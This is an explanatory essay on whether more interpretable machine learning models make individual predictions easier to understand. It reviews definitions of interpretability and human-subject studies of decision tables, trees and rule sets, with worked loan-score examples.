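# Does a more interpretable machine learning model make its individual predictions easier for people to understand?

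## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Interpretable machine learning aims to make the behavior of predictive models understandable to people. Researchers build deliberately simple models and devise methods for explaining models that are too complicated to read. Both kinds of work rest on the expectation that people who receive a decision from a more interpretable model should find it easier to see why the model made that decision. Testing this expectation requires defining "interpretable" and then observing what people do when they are given a model in an experiment.

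### Models, features and predictions

A machine learning model is a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns an output. A computer works out the details of the procedure from past examples. A bank, for instance, might fit a model to its records of earlier borrowers and then apply it to new applicants. Each input fact, such as an applicant's income or number of missed payments, is called a feature. The output for one case is called an individual prediction, whether it is a forecast, a yes-or-no decision or an estimated price.

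A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. A decision tree is a series of questions (such as "more than two missed payments?") in which each answer leads to another question or an output. A neural network passes the features through layers of multiplications by learned weights and nonlinear transformations. Christoph Molnar notes in the *Methods Overview* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a single neural-network prediction can take millions of multiplications, far more than any person could follow.

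An invented lender with a very small linear model makes the terms concrete. The lender computes

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments

and approves any applicant who scores 4 or more. Someone with an income of 50,000 and one missed payment gets 2 × 5 − 3 × 1 = 7 and receives the loan. With three missed payments the same person would get 10 − 9 = 1, a refusal. Two missed payments would give exactly 4, which is just enough.

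### When the claim is true by definition

In the chapter *Interpretability* of an earlier edition of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar claims that the higher a model's interpretability, "the easier it is for someone to comprehend why certain decisions or predictions" were made. The chapter also gives two definitions of interpretability. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of work on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, follows a survey by Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton in defining it as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo (2016) define it as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. The textbook's third edition, dated March 2025 on Leanpub, still lists all three works in its references. In that edition, Molnar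 also calls interpretability "a fuzzy concept" and advises readers to embrace the fuzziness.

If "more interpretable" means "having decisions whose causes people can more easily understand", as in Miller's definition, the claim is true by definition and there is nothing to test. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), a paper on judging explanation methods, adopts this definition and concludes that a model is more interpretable if a person can more easily trace why it gave a prediction. *What is Interpretability?*, a short definition from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, also ties interpretability to how well people can understand how a system reaches its decisions.

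Suppose an experiment found that applicants understood their refusals better from a list of forty rules than from the two-term score above. Under the definition, the forty rules would then be the more interpretable model, so no result could count against the claim.

Stating a definition does no harm by itself, but people also call models interpretable before any user has seen them, because of how the models are built. Molnar calls this interpretability by design, meaning that the training algorithm searches only among models of an interpretable kind. For example, ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear regression, can only return a linear model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using such models wherever the stakes are high. Rudin thinks an all-purpose definition is impossible because interpretability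 depends on the domain, but adds that an interpretable model usually has a constrained form. A reader who confuses this sense of the word with Miller's will conclude that people find a linear model's predictions easier to understand than a neural network's, but a definition can't establish what people find easier to understand.

The definition from Kim and co-authors leaves more room for the claim to be false, because predicting what a model will output is different from understanding why it does so. On their definition, the claim is that people who can predict a model's outputs will find it easier to understand the reasons for them. Some cases described below show that this doesn't always hold.

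### Fixing interpretability independently

A researcher can test the claim once they have a standard for a model's interpretability other than how well users understand it. One standard is the type of model, such as a formula, a decision tree or a neural network. Another is size, such as whether the lender's score uses two features or eight. A third is visibility, meaning whether the lender prints the formula on the application form or keeps it secret. These standards can rank the same models differently. A secret formula with two features is more interpretable by size than a published formula with eighty, but less interpretable by visibility.

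The same model can be presented in several ways. Instead of the formula, the lender could publish a list of minimum incomes: 20,000 for applicants with no missed payments, 35,000 with one, 50,000 with two and 65,000 with three. The decisions for these applicants would all stay the same. To test whether people handle rules better than arithmetic, a researcher could show the formula to one group and the list to another, and could be confident that any difference in their answers came from the presentation.

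Models of different kinds are harder to compare. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) ask whether all models in a class that researchers have declared interpretable are equally interpretable. They see no obvious way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (stored example cases against which the model matches a new one), even though the parts of each can be counted. A finding from comparing two-feature models with eight-feature models therefore does not by itself extend to comparisons between trees and formulas.

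Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, proposed a framework for such experiments. They treat interpretability as a latent property, which nobody can set or measure directly. Experimenters can vary the number of features, the complexity of the model, the visibility of its internals or the user interface, all of which may influence interpretability. They can then measure outcomes that interpretability may affect, such as how well people simulate the model's predictions, how well they debug it and how far they follow its advice. Each experiment tests the link between a specific factor and a specific outcome. For the loan score, one group might see the formula and another only a series of past decisions, and the experimenter would count how many new decisions each group predicted correctly. The result could be stated in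 terms of visibility and correct predictions, without using the word "interpretability".

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also write that user behavior, not the modeler's intuition, should define what is interpretable. They avoid circular reasoning by naming the factor they test in advance. Before their first experiment, they registered the hypothesis that people would find a visible model with few features the easiest to simulate, and the results could have contradicted it.

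According to the same paper, a factor may affect some of these outcomes differently from others, in which case there is no single answer to which of two models is more interpretable. In its apartment-price experiments, people were better at predicting the output of a small model whose workings they could see, but they followed its predictions no more closely when doing so would have helped them.

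### Understanding a model and understanding one prediction

The textbook claim is that a property of a whole model makes a single output easier for a person to understand. Researchers call understanding of the whole model's behavior global, and understanding of one prediction, or of small changes around it, local. Someone with a global understanding of the loan score knows that a missed payment cancels 15,000 of income for every applicant. Someone with a local understanding might know that the applicant with one missed payment passed with three points to spare, and could have missed one more payment but not two. People can have a local understanding without a global one. For example, a refused applicant who learns that one fewer missed payment would have been enough has learned something useful about the case, but not how much income counts toward the score.

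A model too large to understand as a whole can still make individual predictions that are easy to follow, depending on its form. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 endpoints, far too many to take in, but any one applicant passes through only ten questions. In a linear model with a hundred features, by contrast, each prediction uses all hundred coefficients. *Methods Overview* separates models that are interpretable as a whole from models with interpretable parts and models with interpretable predictions. Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the simplest cases, such as very short trees, "if at all". One example in the chapter of interpretable predictions is an image classifier that finds the stored pictures most similar to a new one and returns their most common label. Showing those pictures fully explains the prediction, no matter how large the stored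 collection is.

A local account can also be a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each feature contributed to one prediction. In a linear model, the simplest version multiplies each feature by its coefficient, so the approved applicant's income contributes +10 and the missed payment −3. Molnar notes that subtracting each feature's average effect gives Shapley values, a popular kind of attribution that people usually associate with black boxes, models whose workings users cannot see or follow. If the lender's average applicant earns 40,000 and has missed one payment, the average effects are +8 and −3, and the approved applicant's Shapley values are +2 for income and 0 for the missed payment. Both accounts are correct, but unless someone explains that Shapley values compare the applicant with the average one, readers of the first account will think the missed payment took away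 three points and readers of the second will think it made no difference.

Predicting an output is different again from knowing why it came about. Imagine an observer who sees the lender's decisions but not the formula, in a town where most people with several missed payments also rent their homes. The observer might decide that the lender turns down renters, and would forecast most decisions correctly for a reason that has no place in the formula. The reverse also happens. A refused applicant may know perfectly well that three missed payments sank the application, and still have no idea how someone with an income of 60,000 and two missed payments would fare. (The score is 6, an approval.)

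How much the "why" matters depends on the user. In the chapter *Goals of Interpretability*, new in the third edition, Molnar describes interpretability as a means to an end. He gives the example of a rejected loan applicant, who needs some justification for the prediction to contest it. A data scientist looking for faults in the same model has other needs. The formula also explains only how the model calculates its prediction, such as subtracting nine points for three missed payments. Its coefficients can show whether missing payments really makes people worse borrowers only if we assume that the model's structure reflects reality.

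### Simulatability and the three levels of evaluation

Much of the vocabulary for these distinctions comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton divides the properties that people associate with interpretable models into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it afterwards, but grants that the boundary is not absolute. Transparency has three levels: simulatability for the entire model, decomposability for single components such as coefficients, and algorithmic transparency for the training algorithm. The loan score is simulatable because a person can keep all of it in mind and work out the result. It is decomposable because the −3 has its own meaning, the effect of one missed payment on the score. Its algorithmic transparency would depend on how the lender arrived at the numbers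 2 and 3. Later writers have not always used this last term in the same way. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure by which a finished model generates its output.

Simulatability is best suited to experiments because it can be turned into a task for a person. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes the test as whether a person, given some input, can reproduce the model's output within a reasonable time and margin of error. The paper notes that this test has no specific protocol. Its survey used multiple-choice questions about the output of mathematical formulas, whereas an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from the actual output of a linear model.

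*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* points out that even a model made of simple rules can have so many that no one could calculate its decision by thought alone. Researchers often limit a model's size for this reason. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for instance, caps the depth of its standard decision trees to ensure their simulatability. The cap is sensible, but it is a guess about what people can manage, and only a test on people could confirm it.

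How realistic such a test should be is the subject of a second framework, from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who distinguish three levels of evaluation.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, loan officers would handle actual applications with and without the formula, and the researcher would count the wrong decisions they caught. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decision making, the benchmark for this level is how well explanations produced by humans help other people complete the task.

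A human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task. For example, volunteers with no experience of lending might answer questions about invented applicants. A functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants and scores the model on a formal proxy, such as the number of coefficients or the depth of a tree. According to the review, this is most useful when a method is still in development, when getting approval for human experiments is not feasible, or when such experiments would raise ethical concerns.

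A proxy cannot test the textbook claim, because the claim is that models which do well on the proxy are easier for people to understand. Miller complained in 2017 that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and a proxy that nobody has checked against users has the same weakness. Human-grounded experiments do test the claim, and they cost less than trials in a working bank, though Doshi-Velez and Kim caution that they need careful design to limit confounding factors. If volunteers can work out a loan score in a quiet online survey, this shows that they can follow the score, but not that a busy loan officer would make better decisions with it.

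### Forward simulation, verification and counterfactual simulation

Experimenters have several ways of turning "easier to comprehend" into a question with a right answer. With the loan score they look like this:

| Test | What the person sees | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | The formula; income 50,000, one missed payment | What will the model's output be? | Approval (score 7) |
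| Verification | The formula; income 50,000, three missed payments; the stated output "approved" | Is this output consistent with the formula? | No (score 1) |
| Counterfactual simulation | Income 50,000, one missed payment, the output "approved", and the formula or an explanation | What would the output be with three missed payments? | Refusal (score 1) |

In forward simulation, the person must predict the model's output unaided. If the question asks for the score itself, the experimenter can record the size of the error, so a closer answer counts as better. If it asks whether the loan is approved or refused, random guessing gets about half the answers right. Common sense may do better, since people can guess that a well-paid applicant with a clean record gets the loan.

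In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed their simulation tests to address such problems. For a baseline, they measured how well people predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanations. They balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so that nobody could succeed just by knowing the true answer. They also kept the explained cases separate from the test cases, because an explanation can reveal the model's output. For example, a volunteer told that income added ten points and a missed payment subtracted three can calculate the answer, seven, without understanding the model.

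In verification, the person only has to check a given answer. This is closer to what an official does when reviewing a decision the model has already made. It can also take less work than forward simulation, because a rough estimate is often enough to expose a wrong output. For an applicant with 50,000 of income and three missed payments, a person who sees that the penalties nearly cancel the income points can reject "approved" without finishing the sum. People who verify outputs well are therefore not necessarily as good at forward simulation.

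Counterfactual simulation comes closer to testing whether people understand why a model made its prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people to edit an input so that the model's output would change. For the approved applicant, many edits would work, such as adding two missed payments or lowering income to any figure below 35,000. Hase and Bansal instead showed people an edited input and asked them to predict the output, which is easier to do on a large scale. Someone who wrongly believes that income alone secured the loan will predict that an applicant with three missed payments would still get it, and that error reveals the misunderstanding.

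However, this test reveals more when the formula is hidden and the person has only an explanation of the first decision. If the person can see the formula, they can ignore the first applicant and work out the second applicant's result from scratch, which makes the task forward simulation with new numbers.

In any of these tests, an experimenter can objectively measure both the number of correct answers and the response time. Response time can show a difference between two presentations that people answer equally accurately. If volunteers make no mistakes with either the lender's formula or the list of minimum incomes, but take twice as long with the formula, the list is easier in an ordinary sense. Response times are harder to interpret without accuracy, since people who guess also answer quickly.

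Subjective measures record how well people say they understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each guess about the model's prediction on a five-point scale. Hase and Bansal asked users to rate how well explanations revealed the reasons for a model's behavior. Ratings are easy to collect and useful, because people who find a model baffling may refuse to use it. But a volunteer who misreads the minus sign in the lender's formula as a plus will give the applicant with three missed payments a score of 19, approve the loan, and still rate the formula perfectly clear. In Hase and Bansal's study, users' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

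## Decision tables, trees and rules compared

Some of the first researchers to test the claim on people compared kinds of model that their field already called interpretable, mainly decision tables, decision trees and lists of rules. They looked for differences in how well people could use these models, and did not include black boxes in their experiments.

### One credit decision in three forms

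Suppose a second lender considers only three facts: whether the applicant has missed more than two payments, whether their income is at least 40,000, and whether someone has agreed to guarantee the loan. A decision table can show this policy. *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, 2004) recommends the format for situations such as credit-risk evaluation. In the table, a dash means the fact makes no difference.

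| More than two missed payments? | Income at least 40,000? | Guarantor? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | Refuse |
| No | Yes | – | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | Approve |
| No | No | No | Refuse |

As a decision tree, the same policy looks like this:

- More than two missed payments?
  - Yes: refuse.
  - No: is income at least 40,000?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No: is there a guarantor?
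      - Yes: approve.
      - No: refuse.

As a list of rules, it takes three lines:

1. If the applicant has missed at most two payments and earns at least 40,000, approve.
2. If the applicant has missed at most two payments and has a guarantor, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

Three yes-or-no facts allow eight kinds of applicant. The table, tree and rules give the same answer for each, but the work of finding it differs. For an applicant with five missed payments, the tree gives a refusal after one question, while someone using the rules must first check that rules 1 and 2 don't apply. Rules can also overlap, since a high earner with a guarantor satisfies both rule 1 and rule 2. That is harmless here because both rules approve the loan, but if they disagreed, the reader would have to know which one took priority. In the table, every applicant matches exactly one row, a property known as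 "single-hit".

These rules are propositional, meaning each condition concerns one feature. An oblique rule combines several features in a single condition. The first lender's rule is oblique because it weighs income against missed payments in one formula. It fits on one line, but the reader has to do arithmetic to use it.

### An advantage for tables

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested decision tables, binary trees, propositional rules and oblique rules on people. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports that the participants were business students with no experience of any of these forms. The models sorted cases into two classes, much as a lender approves or refuses loans. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed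 with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

Huysmans and colleagues measured students' accuracy, response time and confidence in their answers. Decision tables did significantly better on all three. In a vote afterwards on which form was easiest to use, the students clearly preferred tables. Subjective and objective measures do not always agree as they did here.

Only some of the tasks test whether people understand individual predictions. Classifying a case does, because the person has to work out what the model would predict for it. Judging whether two models are equivalent requires understanding both models as a whole, which is easier with tables. A person can compare two tables row by row if they list their conditions in the same order, whereas two trees can test conditions in different orders and still agree on every case. Some of the tables' lead may come from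 comparing whole models, which a refused applicant has no reason to do.

The students were also less accurate, less confident and slower to respond when the models were larger, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the experiment. Huysmans and co-authors suggested that beyond some level of complexity, a model stops being useful in practice even if its form is readable.

Other studies have ranked the forms differently. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites an experiment by Subramanian and co-authors in which trees supported people's decisions better than a hierarchical table when they had to simulate investment strategies. It also cites a comparison in which structured if-then-else text worked better than both trees and tables when people had to identify specific conditions. So the advantage of tables in the 2011 experiment is probably specific to its tasks and participants.

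All four forms put the model's full logic on the page, so a patient enough student could have answered every question correctly from any of them. The experiment can therefore rank ways of writing out a model, but it can't show whether someone with a decision table understands a prediction better than someone who sees only a neural network's output. Later researchers compared trees with black-box models directly.

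### The size of the tree and the length of the path

Piltaver and colleagues studied only classification trees (decision trees that sort cases into classes) and varied their structure. They varied the number of leaves (the endpoints at which the tree gives an output), the branching factor (the number of possible answers to each question), and what they call question depth (how far down the tree a person must go to reach the deepest leaf needed for the task). The second lender's tree has four leaves whoever the applicant is, but the question depth is 1 for the applicant with five missed payments and 3 for anyone whose case depends on a guarantor.

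The trees sorted animals into seven classes, including mammals, birds and reptiles, by features such as whether they had feathers or laid eggs. Each tree had between 3 and 11 leaves. Sixty-nine people did the first task and 52 of them completed the whole survey: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computing specialists, from a research institute in Slovenia and a university in Croatia. Four of the tasks had right answers.

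| Task | What the person did | Mean time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Used the tree to find an animal's class | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Said which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to fall into another given class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agreed with a statement about a class | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Found a property that was unusual for a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

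The first task is forward simulation. The second is close to the version of counterfactual simulation in which people edit an input to change the output, and it was clearly harder. People could nearly always say what the tree would output, but they made mistakes about one time in eight when they had to say what would change that output. Students were right 83% of the time on the second task and experts 96%, so how well someone understands a tree doesn't depend only on its form.

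To separate the three properties, Piltaver and colleagues compared each person's answers on pairs of questions where one property rose by a step and the other two stayed the same. In the classification task, greater question depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and made people rate the question as harder in 16 of 18. It had no effect on the number of correct answers, but almost everyone was right, so there was little room for one. More leaves also slowed people down, except on trivial questions, where the information they needed was close to the top of the tree.

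Depth had the strongest effect of the three properties across the survey, but some of the evidence for this is weaker than the rest. In the "explain" task, the number of mouse clicks required was equal to the question depth, so some of the extra time was just clicking. The classification task needed only one click and gives cleaner evidence, but people could answer some questions from what they knew about animals instead of reading the tree. The researchers had chosen animals so that unfamiliar subject matter wouldn't get in people's way. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, an earlier report on the survey by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, gives an example question about an animal with hair, milk and four legs, which anyone who knows what a mammal is can answer without looking at the tree. Mammals were also just one step down in the smallest trees, so some of the shallow questions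 may have been easy both because they were shallow and because people already knew the answer.

The results were very different when people gave opinions of whole trees. Average ratings of how hard a tree was to comprehend had a correlation of 0.97 with its number of leaves and 0.57 with its depth, the length of its longest path. Over 90% of people found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10. When they compared two trees with 9 leaves each, one 2 levels deep and the other 4, about a third saw no difference and the rest were split.

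The wording of the rating scale helps explain this. To give a tree the top rating, a person had to agree that they could use it on first reading, remember it easily and explain it to someone else without looking at the picture. This tests global understanding, and each additional leaf adds more to remember. To classify an animal, a person only has to follow one path through the tree.

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models explOiting Sophisticated Algorithms* (2025) formally makes the same distinction. It measures a tree's global complexity by its depth, number of nodes and number of leaves, and its local complexity by the number of conditions checked for one case. The longest path determines the maximum local complexity, but many cases may need far fewer checks. For example, a lopsided tree with 11 leaves can classify its most common kind of case after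 checking one condition, while a balanced tree with 8 leaves checks three for every case. For those common cases, the larger tree's predictions are easier to follow.

Piltaver and colleagues proposed a measure of tree complexity that can take this into account. It adds up the depths of all the leaves, each multiplied by a weight:

c₁ = Σ wₗ dₗ

Here dₗ is the depth of leaf l and wₗ is its weight. If the weight is the share of cases that end at the leaf, c₁ is the average number of questions per case. Suppose half of the second lender's applicants have missed more than two payments, 30% qualify on income and 20% reach the guarantor question. The average is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 questions. In a town where those shares were 10%, 30% and 60%, it would be 2.5. The tree has four leaves in both towns, so the number of leaves does not reflect this difference, which loan officers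 would notice over a day's work.

A short path can also be a poor explanation, because it may include conditions that made no difference to the prediction. The applicant with an income of 30,000, one missed payment and a guarantor passes through all three questions in the tree, including the one about income. But the guarantor would have been enough for approval at any income. Rule 2 in the list leaves income out, so it explains the approval better. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that a path can involve arbitrarily more features than a logically sufficient explanation of the same prediction. It also shows that a computer can remove the surplus conditions efficiently in practice. Unless they are removed, an applicant who reads the path could reasonably conclude that their income affected the decision.

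### When people prefer the larger model

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked students which model in each pair was more understandable. Three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms produced the models from two datasets, one on labor agreements and one on prescribing contact lenses. The students generally found trees more understandable than rules. They found smaller models more understandable for contact lenses, which fits the usual assumption, but larger ones more understandable for labor agreements.

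Allahyari and Lavesson attribute the difference to background knowledge. They expected the students to know something about employment and little about lenses. Additional steps and features may give readers who know the subject reasons that a shorter model leaves out, but they only give newcomers more to read. This is plausible, but there were only two datasets, and other differences between them could also explain the result. The students also gave opinions and did not have to use the models to predict anything. The larger labor models may have seemed more sensible without being easier to follow, so the result does not contradict Huysmans and co-authors, who recorded slower and less accurate answers for larger models.

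It does count against treating size as the only measure of interpretability. Freitas (2014) objects to the same practice in a position paper on comprehensible classification models, which prompted Piltaver and colleagues to study question depth. They add that algorithms that only minimize size can produce models too crude to be either accurate or comprehensible. For example, the smallest possible tree for loan decisions has one leaf and refuses every applicant, so its output is easy to predict but useless to a lender.

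A model's size also doesn't indicate whether its content makes sense. A loan officer could trace two four-leaf trees equally quickly but would be baffled if one of them refused applicants with one missed payment and approved those with three. Freitas discusses monotonicity constraints as a remedy. These restrict the training algorithm so that, for example, an additional missed payment can never improve an applicant's chances. They make a model easier to accept without necessarily making it smaller.

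Presentation can matter as much as size, and counting leaves doesn't measure it. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare trees on a scale from −3 to 3. People preferred a graphical tree to the same kind of tree in plain text by an average of 2.31, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92. Some of the preference for graphical trees may be habit, since people had used that style throughout the survey. They also preferred meaningful feature and class names to meaningless ones, by 1.54.

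Researchers who design tree-learning algorithms still rely on such counts. *Literati* (2026), which presents a new tree-learning algorithm, describes the interpretability of trees as highly sensitive to the depth of their paths and the number of leaves. The algorithm's trees can split on more complicated conditions than whether a feature exceeds one threshold, so they need fewer leaves. On one dataset, a tree with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. It is unclear whether people would find the smaller tree easier to use, because each split may take longer to work out.

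One alternative is to measure comprehension first and choose trees accordingly. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, researchers trained people to use decision trees to identify suspected cancer cases that needed further tests, and found that how well people understood a tree varied with its characteristics. They then fitted a model to predict how well people would understand a tree, and used it to select trees for a second set of experiments, on Crohn's disease. People's understanding and the accuracy of their classifications both improved significantly.

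## Longer rule sets and more steps of calculation

When people classified animals with a decision tree, some could answer from what they knew about mammals without reading the tree. Researchers can prevent this by inventing a topic, as two groups did in 2019. Both groups made models more complex in measured steps and had people work out single predictions by hand, to find out how much harder each prediction became.

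### Meals and medicines for aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, gave people rules about imaginary aliens. In one version, participants read that a machine learning system had learned what each alien liked to eat in different circumstances. A rule might be that the alien wants vegetables or dairy when it is raining and the alien is grumpy. In the other version, the rules matched drugs to symptoms. Both versions had the same logical structure, but the researchers designed the medical one to feel riskier. Every question was about a new alien, so people had no reason to carry anything over from the last one. A list on the screen showed which foods or drugs belonged to each category, such as grains or antibiotics.

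The rules formed a decision set, in which each line has its own conditions and its own outputs. Lage and colleagues wrote the sets by hand and varied them in three ways, with a separate experiment for each:

- Length: a set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's output had 2 or 5 terms (groups of food or classes of drug).
- New concepts: a set used 1, 3 or 5 concepts that the reader had not met before.
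- Repetition: the conditions that held for the alien in question appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the set.

The researchers call the new concepts cognitive chunks, a term rooted in the psychology of memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that a single item can stand for a lot of information. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to most readers, but three to someone who recognizes the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. In a decision set, a chunk is a combination of conditions that may come up more than once. A lender might care whether applicants "own a home or have had the same job for five years". It could make this chunk explicit by defining such people as "settled" on a separate line and using that word in its rules. It could also leave the chunk implicit and write out the whole condition wherever it applies. *An Evaluation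 of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the fuller report on the same experiments, explains that Lage and co-authors expected people to answer faster when chunks had names.

Each participant did all three kinds of test with the rules in view. In forward simulation, they chose a meal or treatment that fitted the rules. In verification, they judged whether a suggested meal or treatment fitted. In the counterfactual questions, they said whether changing one of the alien's circumstances would change the answer.

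Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, 150 for each of the six experiments, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After a tutorial, everyone tried three practice questions, and those who made a mistake got three more. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who didn't answer all three questions correctly in either set, and of six others who spent more than five minutes on one question, which left 367 people.

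### New concepts cost more than extra lines

The researchers measured response times only for correct answers and compared each time with that person's average, so that slow readers wouldn't distort the results.

| Change to the rule set | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
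| Concepts written out instead of named | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions, and so did naming them. Extra lines and extra output terms had significant effects in only one version, after a correction for the large number of tests. Repetition had no significant effect in either. At these rates, going from two lines to ten adds eight or nine seconds, and going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds.

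However, a line and a concept are not equivalent units, and the experiments' design helps to explain the gap. According to Lage and colleagues, people had to use every new concept in a set to reach the answer. In the length experiment, the alien's conditions appeared three times however long the set was, so readers could scan and pass over most of the added lines. Extra lines mainly make the model bigger, as extra leaves do in a decision tree, while extra concepts add steps to a particular prediction, as a longer path through the tree does.

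Output terms fit the same pattern. The researchers lengthened the outputs rather than the conditions because people can scan conditions for the relevant words but have to read an entire output to know what it allows.

People were faster with fewer, longer lines than with short lines that relied on separately defined named concepts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rule set harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. The names may also have been part of the problem, since a name like "CIA" saves effort only for people who already know what it means. In an example from an earlier version of the study, "windy" means that the alien is checking the news or coughing. The word's ordinary meaning doesn't help, so a reader who sees it in a rule has to look up the definition.

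That earlier version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), used only verification questions. The researchers recruited 600 people and analyzed the answers of 452. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in 2019, and each new concept added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds. In the meals version, each repetition slowed people significantly, by 2.4 seconds. The order of the effects was much the same in both years, and people were slower both times when concepts had names, but the exact number of seconds is less dependable.

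### Slower answers, but not more mistakes

In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the rule sets had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this was because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a rule set difficult could slow down until they were sure. Without that explanation, the result would suggest that people with enough time understand predictions from ten rules as well as predictions from two. In pilot studies that asked for quick answers or set a time limit, accuracy was much lower because people preferred guessing to giving no answer. The researchers expect that under a time limit, the changes that slowed people down would instead cause more errors.

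The 2018 results were less consistent. In the medical version, people made slightly more mistakes with longer rule sets but slightly fewer with more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that difficult material can make people think more slowly and carefully, though their experiments couldn't test this.

A more recent experiment did put people under time pressure. In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026), 186 people played a soldier at a checkpoint deciding whether an approaching vehicle was civilian or a suicide attacker. The decision depended on whether the vehicle held more than one person, whether it slowed down, and whether there were other signs of a threat. Each participant learned one of three models: a short tree that could give an answer after any question, a complete tree that always used all three questions, or a table that listed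 a risk for each of the eight possible combinations. For any given vehicle, all three models gave the same answer.

Participants studied their model for three minutes and then classified vehicles in video clips, with 17 to 28 seconds before each vehicle reached the checkpoint. Users of the short tree made mistakes in 10.1% of trials on average, compared with 12.6% for the complete tree and 13.1% for the table. They also needed fewer trials to master the model, with a median of 47, compared with 52.5 for the complete tree and 50.5 for the table. These differences are small to moderate, but the models differ only in how many steps and entries a person has to deal with.

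Memory accounts for some of the difference. In a surprise test after the trials, 94% of the short tree's users reproduced its classifications perfectly from memory, compared with 79% for the complete tree and 48% for the table. The alien rules stayed on the screen, so people didn't have to memorize them. Keller and colleagues' experiment shows that extra steps can make people less accurate as well as slower, but it had no group without time pressure, so it can't show that the pressure is what made extra steps lead to errors. It also gives a reason for caution about the earlier success of decision tables with business students, who didn't have to memorize eight separate rows.

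### Why the counterfactual questions were hardest

In the alien experiments, the type of question affected accuracy more than the complexity of the rules did. In the length experiments, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of those for a forward simulation question when the task involved medicines, and less than a fifth when it involved meals. People also took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions and rated them one point harder on a five-point scale.

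Most of this probably reflects extra work. With the rules in view, a person can answer a counterfactual question by checking the suggestion against the original circumstances and then the new ones, and comparing the results. Lage and colleagues also think that participants simulated the rules first and then did whatever else the question required. If so, the low accuracy on these questions is weak evidence about whether people understood why the model made its first prediction. They may just have made more mistakes because they had to do two calculations instead of one.

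Verification was also slower than forward simulation, by 4 to 16 seconds depending on the experiment. With the alien rules, people couldn't make the kind of rough estimate that can reveal a wrong loan score. Each suggestion contained two specific items, and people had to find each item's group before checking the groups against the rules.

The kinds of complexity ranked in the same order whichever question people answered. Lage and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to compare rule sets could use forward simulation alone, which is cheaper. They also found that people's ratings of difficulty followed their response times, so asking people how difficult a question is might be enough. They are cautious about relying on ratings, because workers on Mechanical Turk earn a fixed fee for the task. A question that takes longer lowers their hourly pay, and their ratings may partly reflect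 this.

The screening limits how far these results apply. It removed more than half of the people recruited. Some of them were probably rushing to collect the fee, but others may have found the rules too difficult, since the researchers had designed the tasks with expert users in mind. People who struggle with two-line rules are the most likely to fail with ten-line ones, so removing them could hide an effect on accuracy. The times measure how much complexity slows down people who can already handle logical rules, a group that may not include a refused loan applicant.

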